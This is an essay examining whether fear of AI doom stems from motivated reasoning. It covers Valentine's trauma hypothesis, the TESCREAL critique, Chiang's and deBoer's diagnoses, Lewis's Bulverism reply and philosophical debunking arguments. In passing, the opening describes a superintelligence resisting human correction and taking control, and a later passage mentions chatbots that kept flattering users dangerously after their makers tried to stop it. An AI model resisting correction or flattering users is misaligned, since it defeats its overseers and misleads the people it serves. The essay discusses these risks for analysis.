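# Is Concern about AI Doom Motivated Reasoning? The Charge, the Bulverism Reply and the Relevance of a Belief's Origins

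## What is the charge, and who makes it?

AI doom, or AI existential risk, is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual argument for taking it seriously begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and moves on to superintelligence, a system far better at that work than any human. Developers do not know how to give such a system goals they can rely on. According to the argument, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction and the ability to do so successfully.

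Writers have made this case at book length for more than a decade. A reviewer for Lawfare names Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) as forerunners of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5 percent and Soares at above 95 percent, according to Sigal Samuel's 2025 Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. Many others think the risk is much smaller but real. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Lawfare reviewer thinks the 2025 book's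 thesis is unproven because it depends on how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

Some critics skip those questions and instead explain why the believers hold their view. They attribute it to motivated reasoning, in which what a person wants to be true, or gains from believing, helps shape the conclusion alongside the evidence. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in 1990. She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memories and choose rules of inference in ways that favor it, but only as far as they could still justify it to a neutral observer. Motivated reasoners therefore have arguments for their conclusions and usually feel objective.

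Few people want humanity to die, so a critic who makes this charge needs to explain what believers gain from such a frightening belief. In the psychological form of the charge, they gain an outlet for distress that began elsewhere; in the religious form, meaning and a part in a cosmic drama; and in the financial form, money and standing. The blogger daveshap makes the financial charge in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, arguing that well-known doomers (people who rate the risk as high) now owe their wealth and fame to "selling doom." The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, holds that prophets of destruction "serve the same interests" as prophets of paradise, but his point concerns who profits from a belief and leaves open why anyone holds it.

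The charge often runs together three claims: that a motive exists, that the motive produced the belief, and that the belief is therefore false or unsupported. If a researcher is paid to work on AI risk, a critic can establish the motive with a payslip. The critic would need the history of the researcher's opinions to show that the salary produced the belief, and might find that the worry came years before the job. Showing that the belief is false would require facts about AI systems. Showing only that it is unsupported would require examining the researcher's reasons, or arguing that whatever produced the belief is a poor guide to the truth.

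### Distress that began elsewhere

A careful version of the psychological charge comes from inside the community it describes. In mid-2025, Valentine, a writer who joined the rationalist movement in 2011, posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. The movement grew around the forum, and many of its readers think AI may kill them.

Valentine starts with his parents, who remember warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and who shrugged off later alarms about overpopulation, the year-2000 computer bug and the Mayan calendar. His father's theory is that people who cannot face their own deaths project the fear onto the world. Valentine thinks this is partly right but proposes an earlier source. He supposes that many very intelligent people suffered some pain in infancy, before they had concepts such as "mother" or any sense that objects persist.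 Because they could not have stored the pain as the memory of an event, it colors how reality itself looks to them. On this account, the infant inside still wants to be held, and it can cry only by painting the world as horrifying and using the adult's intellect to convey the horror.

When such people gather, they confirm one another's horror. Being heard feels a little like an answer to the inner infant, but it still hasn't been held, so it cries louder. An outsider would see the group agree on doom, find framings that make doom seem worse, and then agree on those. Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, an acoustic illusion in which a pitch seems to rise endlessly but actually loops.

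Valentine suggests a motive for the belief and suspects that this motive inflates it, but he does not call the belief false. He finds "some sound logic" in the arguments, calls the concern real, and admits that he is unsure whether the trauma model describes LessWrong at all. He thinks the reality of the problem protects the distress from scrutiny, because anyone who points to the distress will be told that the danger is real, which is true but beside the point.

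He proposes what he calls a collective stop-loss order, after an investor's instruction to sell at a preset price. If things feel basically the same in January 2028 as they did in mid-2025, he says, the community should pause and consider whether emotional work matters more than AI strategy. He chose the date because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 that put the decisive events in 2027.

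Oliver Habryka replied that 2028 is too early. He said most people he knows with fairly short timelines think catastrophe is most likely between roughly 2032 and 2037, so a 2028 without catastrophe would contradict perhaps a fifth of the forecasts on record. Valentine agreed that he had misjudged what people were predicting. But a later date would not fix the test. Valentine expects that, if he is right, the chosen month will bring no catastrophe and plenty of reasons to keep worrying. Someone who soberly expects a catastrophe in 2034 predicts the same thing for 2028. Another commenter added that a year without catastrophe would be evidence about when superintelligence will come, but hardly any about how dangerous it will be.

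The thread contains a little evidence about the Shepard tone. An *AI 2027* co-author wrote that his estimate had moved about a year later over the previous year, and a reader joked that things would be fine if this continued, because a deadline that moves back a year every year never arrives. The co-author also wrote that his timelines had not been lengthening between 2020 and 2024. One forecaster is only weak evidence, but an estimate that lengthens in some years and not in others looks more like a response to news than a loop.

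A commenter proposed a more promising test that didn't require waiting. Some topics in AI safety have more emotional pull than strategic importance, and the commenter put forecasts of AI arrival dates in this group. Technical work on the inner workings of models is the reverse. If Valentine is right, people should crowd toward the emotional topics. The commenter's impression was that they do, and that Valentine's account fits one distinct group, perhaps a majority, but is basically wrong about another, whose members engage with the problem strategically. No one in the thread offered counts to support this. If the impression is accurate, distress would explain a good deal of the alarm, but a sizable minority would have reached the same worry without it.

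Other readers objected that a traumatized person can still be right about a threat, and that people with no connection to LessWrong have reached similar conclusions about AI. One asked why childhood trauma would distort a researcher's judgment about AI risk but not about subjects where results are easy to check. Valentine answered that strong psychological influences make it harder to tell what is real, and that he was not refuting the case for AI risk. One reader thought the whole idea was too close to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining how an opponent came to be wrong without first showing that he is wrong.

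The post also doesn't single out trauma as the cause. One commenter thought apocalyptic belief was more likely an excuse for ignoring overdue bills and dirty dishes, which hardly matter if the world is ending. Valentine himself remarks that frightening ideas spread because they frighten people, whatever their merits, and says he is not attached to the details of his model. Infant pain, fear of death, avoidance of chores and the spread of alarm would each produce a community that talks a great deal about doom. Valentine has no measurements to distinguish among these explanations, so his post does little more than make it plausible that *some* motive is at work.

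His parents' list of failed alarms doesn't depend on a theory of infancy. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places AI last in a line of predicted catastrophes that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. This argument from track record has some force, since many people lived to see that the predicted mass starvation did not come. It has less force against predictions of extinction, because no one would be left to record a correct one.

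### A secular religion

The comparison between AI and religion is older than the present boom. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci published "Apocalyptic AI" in 2008. An essay for the Social Science Research Council draws on Geraci to argue that stories about AI follow a Judeo-Christian pattern in which upheaval prepares the way for a new Eden. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski later made a similar comparison in a well-known talk. The most influential version is now "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

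TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists want posthuman minds to spread through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence to transform everything. Rationalism is the LessWrong community's project of reasoning better, effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements explain why companies are racing to build AGI.

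Part of their case is that transhumanism came from twentieth-century eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, and that the other movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that they also claim the community has kept the eugenicists' obsession with IQ and their discriminatory attitudes, and that it has an eschatology, a doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate, with both a utopia and an apocalypse. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, restate the argument and add that the humanity AI safety hopes to save does not in practice include Black and marginalized people.

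The rest of the case is about machines and their effects, and does not depend on Huxley. Engineers can test a product with a specific application against that application, but a system meant for everything has no such specification. AGI therefore "cannot be appropriately tested for safety," according to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces. Gebru and Torres also argue that the race to build AGI consumes resources, exploits workers and harms people who are already badly off, and that talk of extinction lets companies pose as guardians of the future while they evade responsibility for the damage. The point about testing is technical, while the ethical point about neglected harms depends partly on whether attention to a future catastrophe really draws attention away from present ones, which is an empirical question. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of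 AI research* (2025) makes the complaint about definition without the history of eugenics, arguing that researchers disagree about what AGI is.

None of this is evidence against the belief that AI could end humanity. If anything, a powerful technology that nobody can test for safety is a reason for alarm, and Torres is alarmed. In a May 2026 interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, they said that even the best outcome of the AGI race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated." Torres and Yudkowsky both want the race to stop, but they disagree about what should come afterwards. Yudkowsky still hopes that a safe superintelligence will one day help humanity settle the galaxy, and Torres regards that hope as the root of the problem.

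In the same interview Torres describes TESCREAL as a secular religion that can contain a "clash of eschatologies." It promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and a literal heaven among the stars. The singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, resembles the Rapture, AI apocalypse resembles the last judgment, and freezing corpses for later revival resembles resurrection. On this view, doomers and the accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible belong to the same movement, though they disagree. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Torres includes in the movement, applies the religious comparison only to the doomers. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, he blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult."

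A similarity between two stories does not show that one caused the other, but Torres does make a causal claim. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, they write that a group of twentieth-century atheists found their lives short of meaning and invented a new religion in response. This is at least a recognizable hypothesis about transhumanist hope, but it fits the fear of AI less well. In the Judeo-Christian pattern the catastrophe leads to a new Eden, whereas in Yudkowsky's forecast everyone dies and nothing follows. Yudkowsky also began as an enthusiast who wanted to hasten superintelligence, and changed his mind after studying the problem. If he had needed AI to be his savior, he would have had a strong motive to remain an enthusiast. Torres could answer that saving the world from a dangerous AI supplies as much meaning as building a godlike one, and they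 do note that many in the movement see themselves as saving the world. But if the need for meaning predicts hope and fear equally well, it cannot explain why a particular person came to fear AI.

Samuel borrows less from theology. She compares the debate to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck, because she was gripped by Yudkowsky and Soares's case while reading it and then by the opposing case when she turned to people who regard AI as normal technology. She concluded that these were two worldviews, each made up of interlocking assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and values. Faults in such a system are hard to spot from outside. The charge in the headline is only against the doomers, but Samuel applies the diagnosis to both camps. She also sets out arguments for the doomers' view, which the headline implies they lack. Two of these are that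 companies grow their models instead of designing them, and that chatbots kept flattering users in dangerous ways after their makers had tried to stop it. People who hold a worldview can have good reasons for it. Samuel recommends taking each story apart and examining the pieces, which leads back to questions about AI.

### Does the bundle hold together?

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, gave the fullest reply to Gebru and Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, arguing that the label groups together people who agree on very little. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that those who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan says Torres writes as though anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all, though plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real dispute is over whether AI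 might cause extinction within 30 years. People who believe this worry about AI, and people who do not believe it worry more about climate change.

Brennan grants that the label has a use, since it may help outsiders to Silicon Valley see what Yudkowsky and Andreessen have in common. Both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats argue would notice mainly their shared faith in elections and equal laws. Brennan told Religion News Service in 2026 that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so close to his, and compared them to Lutherans, who most dislike another kind of Lutheran.

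This reply is partly wrong, because Torres knows that the members of the bundle disagree. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that doomers and accelerationists share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody. But the complaint about loose membership is fair. In a single Truthdig article, Torres defines a TESCREAList first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of its ideologies. An effective altruist who posts on LessWrong and rejects transhumanism meets only the second definition.

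Brennan also goes too far in claiming that philosophy is barely relevant. Whether machines can surpass human minds depends partly on what one takes a mind to be. Values also matter when the probability of extinction is small. Gebru recalls an acquaintance at an effective altruism conference more than a decade ago who argued that even a tiny chance of extinction should take priority over everything else because so many people might live in the future. Brennan replies that no significant number of people reason from tiny chances. Yudkowsky and Soares certainly do not, and anyone who puts the chance above 95 percent has reason to worry if they want people alive today to go on living, whatever they think about future generations.

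Torres's own description of the dispute between doomers and accelerationists damages the religious charge most. If the two camps hold the same worldview and differ over the probability of doom, that worldview cannot be what makes the doomers' estimate high, because the accelerationists share it and their estimate is low. It may well explain why both camps find superintelligence worth arguing about when most people do not.

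## What is Bulverism, and does it answer the charge?

C. S. Lewis first described the mistake in a magazine column in March 1941, and expanded it in 1944 into an essay called "Bulverism". He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because they can assume the opponent is wrong and explain what led to the error. But the father's claim about triangles is true, and it would still be true if he had made it only to feel superior to his wife.

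Lewis's other example is a bank balance. Suppose he has done his accounts and believes he has a large sum at the bank, and someone suspects him of wishful thinking. The doubter can settle the matter only by checking the figures. Lewis's psychology becomes relevant only if the figures are wrong, in which case a hidden wish may well explain the mistake. Lewis therefore allows psychological explanations of an error, but only after someone has found it on independent grounds, and he applies the same rule to "all systems of thought."

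Philosophers use the broader term "genetic fallacy" for inferring that a belief is true or false solely from where it came from. Someone who began to worry about AI after watching *The Terminator* had a poor source but may be right, and a belief from a distinguished laboratory may be false. Bulver's trick is slightly different because he assumes his opponent is wrong instead of inferring it, and the story about motives keeps the audience from noticing. Lewis feared the trick because anyone can use it, and he warned that "reason itself is discredited" when each side turns it on the other.

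### A devil in Silicon Valley's image

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a BuzzFeed essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) began with a scenario from Elon Musk. An AI built to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields and wipes out humanity as a side effect. Chiang observed that most people find this absurd and asked why so many technologists take it seriously. His answer was that they are already surrounded by companies that behave this way. Startups pursue growth single-mindedly, try to destroy their competitors and resist outside control. He argued that corporations also lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognize one's own condition, because markets don't reward managers for using theirs. When Silicon Valley's capitalists imagined superintelligence, he wrote, they "unconsciously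 created a devil in their own image."

Chiang rejected the more cynical explanation that technology companies were stirring up fear of AI to distract the public from their own conduct. If they were, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg would be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Chiang concluded that the fears were probably genuine, though this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat." He thought they reflected technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

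Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in 2018 in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations resemble the AI in the scenario, since both are optimizers, processes that push relentlessly toward one goal and ignore the rest of what people value. But he argued that this resemblance is no reason to dismiss the fear. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, which is no reason to doubt that black holes exist. Fusion power plants would work rather like stars, which is no reason to think that nobody will build one. The resemblance arguably supports the fear. If companies made up of human beings already sacrifice human values to meet a target, a far more capable optimizer with no human beings inside it looks more worrying.

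Alexander made up a few diagnoses of this kind to show how easy they are to produce. In one, Einstein imagined black holes, super-stars that suck in everything around them, because he was a superstar whose fame helped science departments suck money away from the humanities. In another, nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because they were living in one: Enrico Fermi's discoveries led to Leo Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt, which led to a weapons project and then to two ruined cities. These stories are about as plausible as Chiang's, yet black holes and chain reactions are real. If a method can produce a plausible story whether or not a belief is true, its stories can't be used to decide which beliefs to drop.

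In his own practice, he added, he is reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient very well, whereas Chiang had diagnosed projection in all of Silicon Valley. He gave the example of a woman who says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist might decide that she unconsciously hates them herself and attributes the feeling to him because that is more comfortable, when in fact the husband has been abusing them.

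Alexander also disputed the history. The theory came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. This is a good objection to the idea that Silicon Valley invented the fear. It is a weaker objection to Chiang, who asked why technologists find the scenario convincing, because an idea from Oxford could catch on in California for the reason he gave. Alexander thought this version of the charge was hopelessly weak. He compared it to doubting global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign about it and Hollywood has its own scandals.

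Some Slate Star Codex readers thought Alexander had attacked the wrong argument. One of them, komponisto, took Chiang to be saying that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, which is not an argument against AI risk. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* likewise presented the essay as a warning about predatory capitalism. They are right about the emphasis, since Chiang spends far longer on Uber's car loans, Facebook's advertising and Google's market power than on machines. But he also dismisses the danger from AI, telling readers that they need to worry about Google's hold over online business and not about its DeepMind research division. Alexander had also seen the essay under a blunter headline, "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism."

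Other readers complained that Alexander had given no object-level argument, meaning one about what AI systems will do rather than about the people who discuss them. He answered that he would respond to such an argument if Chiang ever made one, and linked to his older FAQ on superintelligence. A commenter called Not A Random Name found the post no more persuasive than a request to trust its author, and pointed out that Chiang could still be right for some other reason even if his reasoning was refuted.

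Chiang did make a few brief arguments about AI itself. He wrote that the notion of superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on incomprehensible theorems. A reader replied that if a billion forms are equally likely, only someone lacking imagination would think most of them safe to live with. Chiang also found it odd that a machine able to solve problems beyond any human would never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Another commenter, Sniffnoy, replied that the machine might know its makers meant something else and not care, just as people don't care that they are failing to spread their genes as widely as possible. These exchanges are inconclusive, but either side could build on them.

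University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes Chiang's later argument against an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design better and better versions of themselves without end. He thinks the idea becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. He also stands by his diagnosis, and told Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. Lewis's rule is a fair reply to what Chiang told Klein, but answering the New Yorker article requires defending the plausibility of an intelligence explosion.

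### Freddie deBoer and the most important time in history

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer argues from probability that people should be modest about their place in time, just as Copernicus removed the Earth from the center of the universe. He takes 300,000 years as a conservative figure for the span of human existence, past and future, and 100 years as a long life. On those figures, any given person is very unlikely to be alive during the most important period in history. DeBoer allows that it could happen, but he thinks only extraordinary evidence should persuade anyone that it has. He then asks Yudkowsky, Sam Altman, Alexander and many others how much of their view of the future comes from a "deep-seated need to believe that their times are important."

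Here deBoer gives a reason for thinking his opponents are wrong before he explains why they made the mistake, which is the order Lewis demanded. His argument therefore depends on whether that reason is good.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander first corrected deBoer's figure for 100 years out of 300,000, which is about 0.03 percent rather than 0.33. The larger problem is that the calculation suits only events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes, while the likelihood of events that people cause changes over time. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in a nuclear false alarm in 1983, within deBoer's lifetime, which would be a remarkable coincidence if every century carried the same risk.

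One alternative is to spread events evenly across people. DeBoer himself notes that about 7 percent of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, and that figure is the right starting point for questions such as whether the greatest playwright in history is alive today.

Alexander prefers to assume that inventions and economic upheavals occur in proportion to technological and economic progress. World output has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since deBoer was born, so two-thirds of all growth in absolute terms has come in his lifetime. Alexander thinks this measure exaggerates the importance of the present. A new tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 adds more corn than an agricultural revolution that raises it from 10 to 100, but matters far less. He therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts the same. On that scale,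 about 20 percent of output growth and about 15 percent of productivity growth fall within deBoer's lifetime, and Alexander uses the 15 percent figure. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's definition of the singularity as an economic change on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Because there have been two such changes, he doubles the 15 percent and gets roughly a 30 percent chance of another in a lifetime.

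The estimate is rough. It rests on two past events and assumes that a lifetime from now on will see as much proportional growth as deBoer's has, and Alexander admits to shortcuts that could change his results by a factor of two or three. Still, it is enough to refute the claim that expecting such a change is absurd on its face. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 0.03 percent needs evidence about 3,000 times likelier if the change is coming than if it isn't, while someone who starts at 30 percent needs evidence a little over twice as likely. Either figure is only a starting point, which more specific evidence can override. Alexander notes that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05 percent, but a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number.

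The 30 percent doesn't bear directly on AI doom, because people lived through the Industrial Revolution. For an apocalypse, Alexander tentatively offers 7 percent. If the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetimes. He says this is not the probability that the world will end soon, since humanity may have millions of years and trillions of people ahead of it. He doesn't know how to calculate that probability. The exchange doesn't support a high estimate of the danger from AI, and Alexander didn't claim that it does.

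A year later, deBoer's *The Rage of the AI Guy* relied much more on psychology. It traced the excitement about AI to two "pillars", dissatisfaction with modern life and the natural tendency to think one's own time the most important. He wrote that believers really want to escape from pointless meetings, student loans and traffic, and from aging and death. This explanation fits people who expect AI to cure aging better than people who expect it to kill them, though deBoer applies it to both. He also guessed that the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who had written that critics underrate AI, was touchy on the subject because he used language models to do his writing. Mounk objected, and deBoer added a note accepting that Mounk does not.

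A newsletter writer answered deBoer by name in "Bulverism is a waste of everyone's time", posted in The Motte's discussion thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* (2025). The writer retells Lewis's bank balance example with a checking account of €2,000, and adds that anyone with real grounds for doubting the balance, such as the owner having recently asked for a loan, should bring them up. The writer concludes that even if every AI enthusiast were running away from boredom and death, this would be no evidence about whether their predictions will come true.

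The writer expects artificial general intelligence to take much longer than either utopians or doomers think, and assumes that some wishful thinking lies behind any breathless forecast. They also give deBoer credit for arguing about the facts. DeBoer describes chatbots that invent citations, and points out that the Human Genome Project changed medicine far less than people had promised and that cars had visibly remade the United States within 25 years of going on mass sale. Some of his claims have aged badly, including that language models cannot reason, but they could be tested against events, unlike a theory about Mounk's insecurities.

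Readers did what Lewis had predicted. One commenter on deBoer's 2024 essay made the fair point that his argument was like citing the rarity of plane crashes after a wing has come off, then wondered whether deBoer was projecting his own wish to believe that the present is ordinary. In the thread on The Motte, a commenter decided that deBoer was not debating honestly and that his facts were a pretext.

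In 2026 deBoer tried a better approach, one that didn't require guessing at anyone's motives. He offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective. According to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, "normal" included any unemployment rate up to 18 percent, which leaves room for a great deal of disruption. It also isn't clear that the two men disagree about the outcome. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) put the chance of AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2034, so deBoer could win without contradicting Alexander's forecast. The result would provide little evidence about extinction either way.

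### What the reply can and cannot do

The Bulverism reply shows that a motive for holding a belief does not make the belief false, whether the motive is dread, ambition or the need for a substitute religion that Émile Torres sees in the TESCREAL movements. It does not support the fear of AI doom itself. In Lewis's example, the accuser's bad argument does not show that the depositor has the money. Likewise, Alexander's reply to Chiang gave a reader with no opinion about AI risk no new reason to worry.

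The reply also fails against a critic who has argued about the facts as well. Lewis lets critics explain an error once they have shown it, but believers will seldom agree that anyone has shown it. DeBoer probably sees his essays as a refutation followed by an explanation. A reader who finds the refutation weak will see mostly the explanation and call it Bulverism. That label adds nothing to the complaint that his arguments failed, and supporting the complaint requires answering them, as Alexander did with the 0.03 percent figure.

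Lewis also chose an unusually convenient example, a bank balance, which his doubter can check by adding up the accounts in front of him. Nobody can look up whether a superintelligence will kill everyone, and specialists who have spent years on the question still disagree. Most people will never work through the arguments themselves and so, unlike Lewis's doubter, have to decide whose to trust.

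## When does the origin of a belief bear on how far to trust it?

People deciding whom to trust look at the speakers as well as at what they say. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, is the best-known defense of doing this with AI risk. Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. A householder who takes what he calls the inside view questions them on the merits and is completely convinced after an hour. A householder who takes the outside view notices that the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes from experience that they are a cult, even without finding the flaw in their argument.

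Cegłowski had a personal reason to be wary of scenarios about superintelligence. As a young man, he listened to a late-night radio show about the paranormal while driving home through the Vermont woods, and would pull over under a streetlight, sure that aliens were about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade. The superintelligence scenarios gave him the same feeling.

The outside view has a sound basis, because groups that look like the robed visitors have nearly always been wrong, and a listener can know this without being able to follow their reasoning. But it works only if the features that put the listener off are associated with error, and many on Cegłowski's list aren't obviously so. He complained that believers in superintelligence are grandiose, that rich men in the industry think they are Batman, and that some of them imitate the scheming machine they fear.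 These complaints are mostly about what the belief does to people, and a true belief in a coming catastrophe might have the same effects. One of his complaints does concern reliability. He said that enthusiasts give more credit to more outlandish ideas about AI risk, and a community that did this would be rewarding something other than accuracy. He also named Stephen Hawking among those who found the argument persuasive, and someone taking the outside view would have to consider that too.

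A LessWrong commenter called one of the opening lines of Cegłowski's talk "classic Bulverism". In that line, Cegłowski described the computer that takes over the world as a stock science fiction plot that deserves attention only because so many people believe it. The commenter also used the talk's first anecdote to argue against him. When someone at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere, the physicists did the calculation instead of laughing at the idea.

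This is unfair to the talk as a whole, because Cegłowski gave eleven arguments about AI before he turned to the believers. One is that Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier. Another is that people can't build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of building a machine whose values survive thousands of redesigns, though that is if anything a reason to worry. But Cegłowski also wanted the outside view to sway listeners who found none of the eleven convincing, and here he and the commenter disagree. The commenter advised people who can't judge the arguments on their merits to have no opinion, yet also pointed out that nobody playing Russian roulette is "agnostic" about the bullet. People who can't judge the arguments still have to decide how worried to be, and the commenter gave them no way to do so.

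### When a cause undermines a belief

In a debunking argument, a critic tries to show that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it doesn't track the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it has no suitable connection with the truth. If both hold, the belief is unjustified. For example, someone who settled a question by flipping a coin can't reasonably keep believing the answer once they remember how they got it. Kahane also counts motivated thinking as off track, and gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the exact opposite.

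The causal premise is much harder to establish than it looks. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. The argument works only if the off-track process explains the belief so fully that no truth-tracking process contributes to it. Kahane discusses a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease played a part, it may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or it may have driven him to look for good reasons, which then sustained his belief. A debunker would have to show that the disease also distorted his search for reasons.

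Critics of AI doom seldom get this far. The infant distress Valentine describes, or a salary, could explain why someone spends years reading about AI without explaining what they concluded from it. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes the field's habit of bold prediction to vague theory, the worldviews of the people involved and "opportunistic temptations". All of these could influence forecasts of paradise as well as of extinction, and evidence could still have partly shaped either forecast.

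Even a successful debunking argument proves less than critics tend to want. Kahane stresses that it can show only that a person isn't justified in believing something, and that it may apply to both sides of a dispute. It is strongest when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. That suggests it would undermine a figure such as Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent more than it would the claim that developers can't yet give an AI reliable goals, because other people can inspect the arguments for that claim.

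Much of the later discussion starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He noticed afterwards that Oxford's students tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is, while Harvard's tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

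*You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of White believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief, but it is also a good reason for it. According to *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016), White thinks that when a belief's cause looks worrying, the worry comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled because equally able people at Harvard concluded the opposite, and the story of how he came to Oxford gives him no further reason for doubt. White also warns against requiring people to establish their own reliability on independent grounds before they trust a belief. Nobody could do this for everything they believe, so the requirement would lead to general skepticism.

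Vavova disagrees with White about the role of disagreement. She imagines an experiment in which volunteers watch a video and then read data on pet therapy for elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data overwhelmingly favorable and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters later tell her that half the volunteers saw subliminal cues that made them misread the data, but that they can't reveal who was in which half. She can't reply that the data really were overwhelming and that she must have been in the half that saw no cues, because she would think so either way. She should become less confident, even if nobody disagrees with her about pet therapy.

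For the volunteer, error went from possible to probable. Anyone might have been primed at some time, but that possibility alone doesn't require anyone to change their mind. On Vavova's principle, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken, where "independent" means setting aside the belief itself and the arguments for it. They don't need to prove themselves reliable first, so the principle avoids the skepticism that White feared. By this standard Cohen should worry, because he considered the two universities equally good. He could stop worrying if he learned, say, that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that their students followed them like gurus, while Oxford's were dull.

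In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere describes a pattern similar to Cohen's, in which people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimate of the risk. He suspects social pressure, since separating people from their ordinary lives makes them more receptive to new ideas, whether true or false. A newcomer who had thought the Bay Area was no better than home for judging AI is in Cohen's position and should lower her estimate somewhat. One who moved there to work alongside the people building the systems has an independent reason to think the move improved her judgment. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who stopped worrying after joining a department where everyone finds talk of extinction embarrassing.

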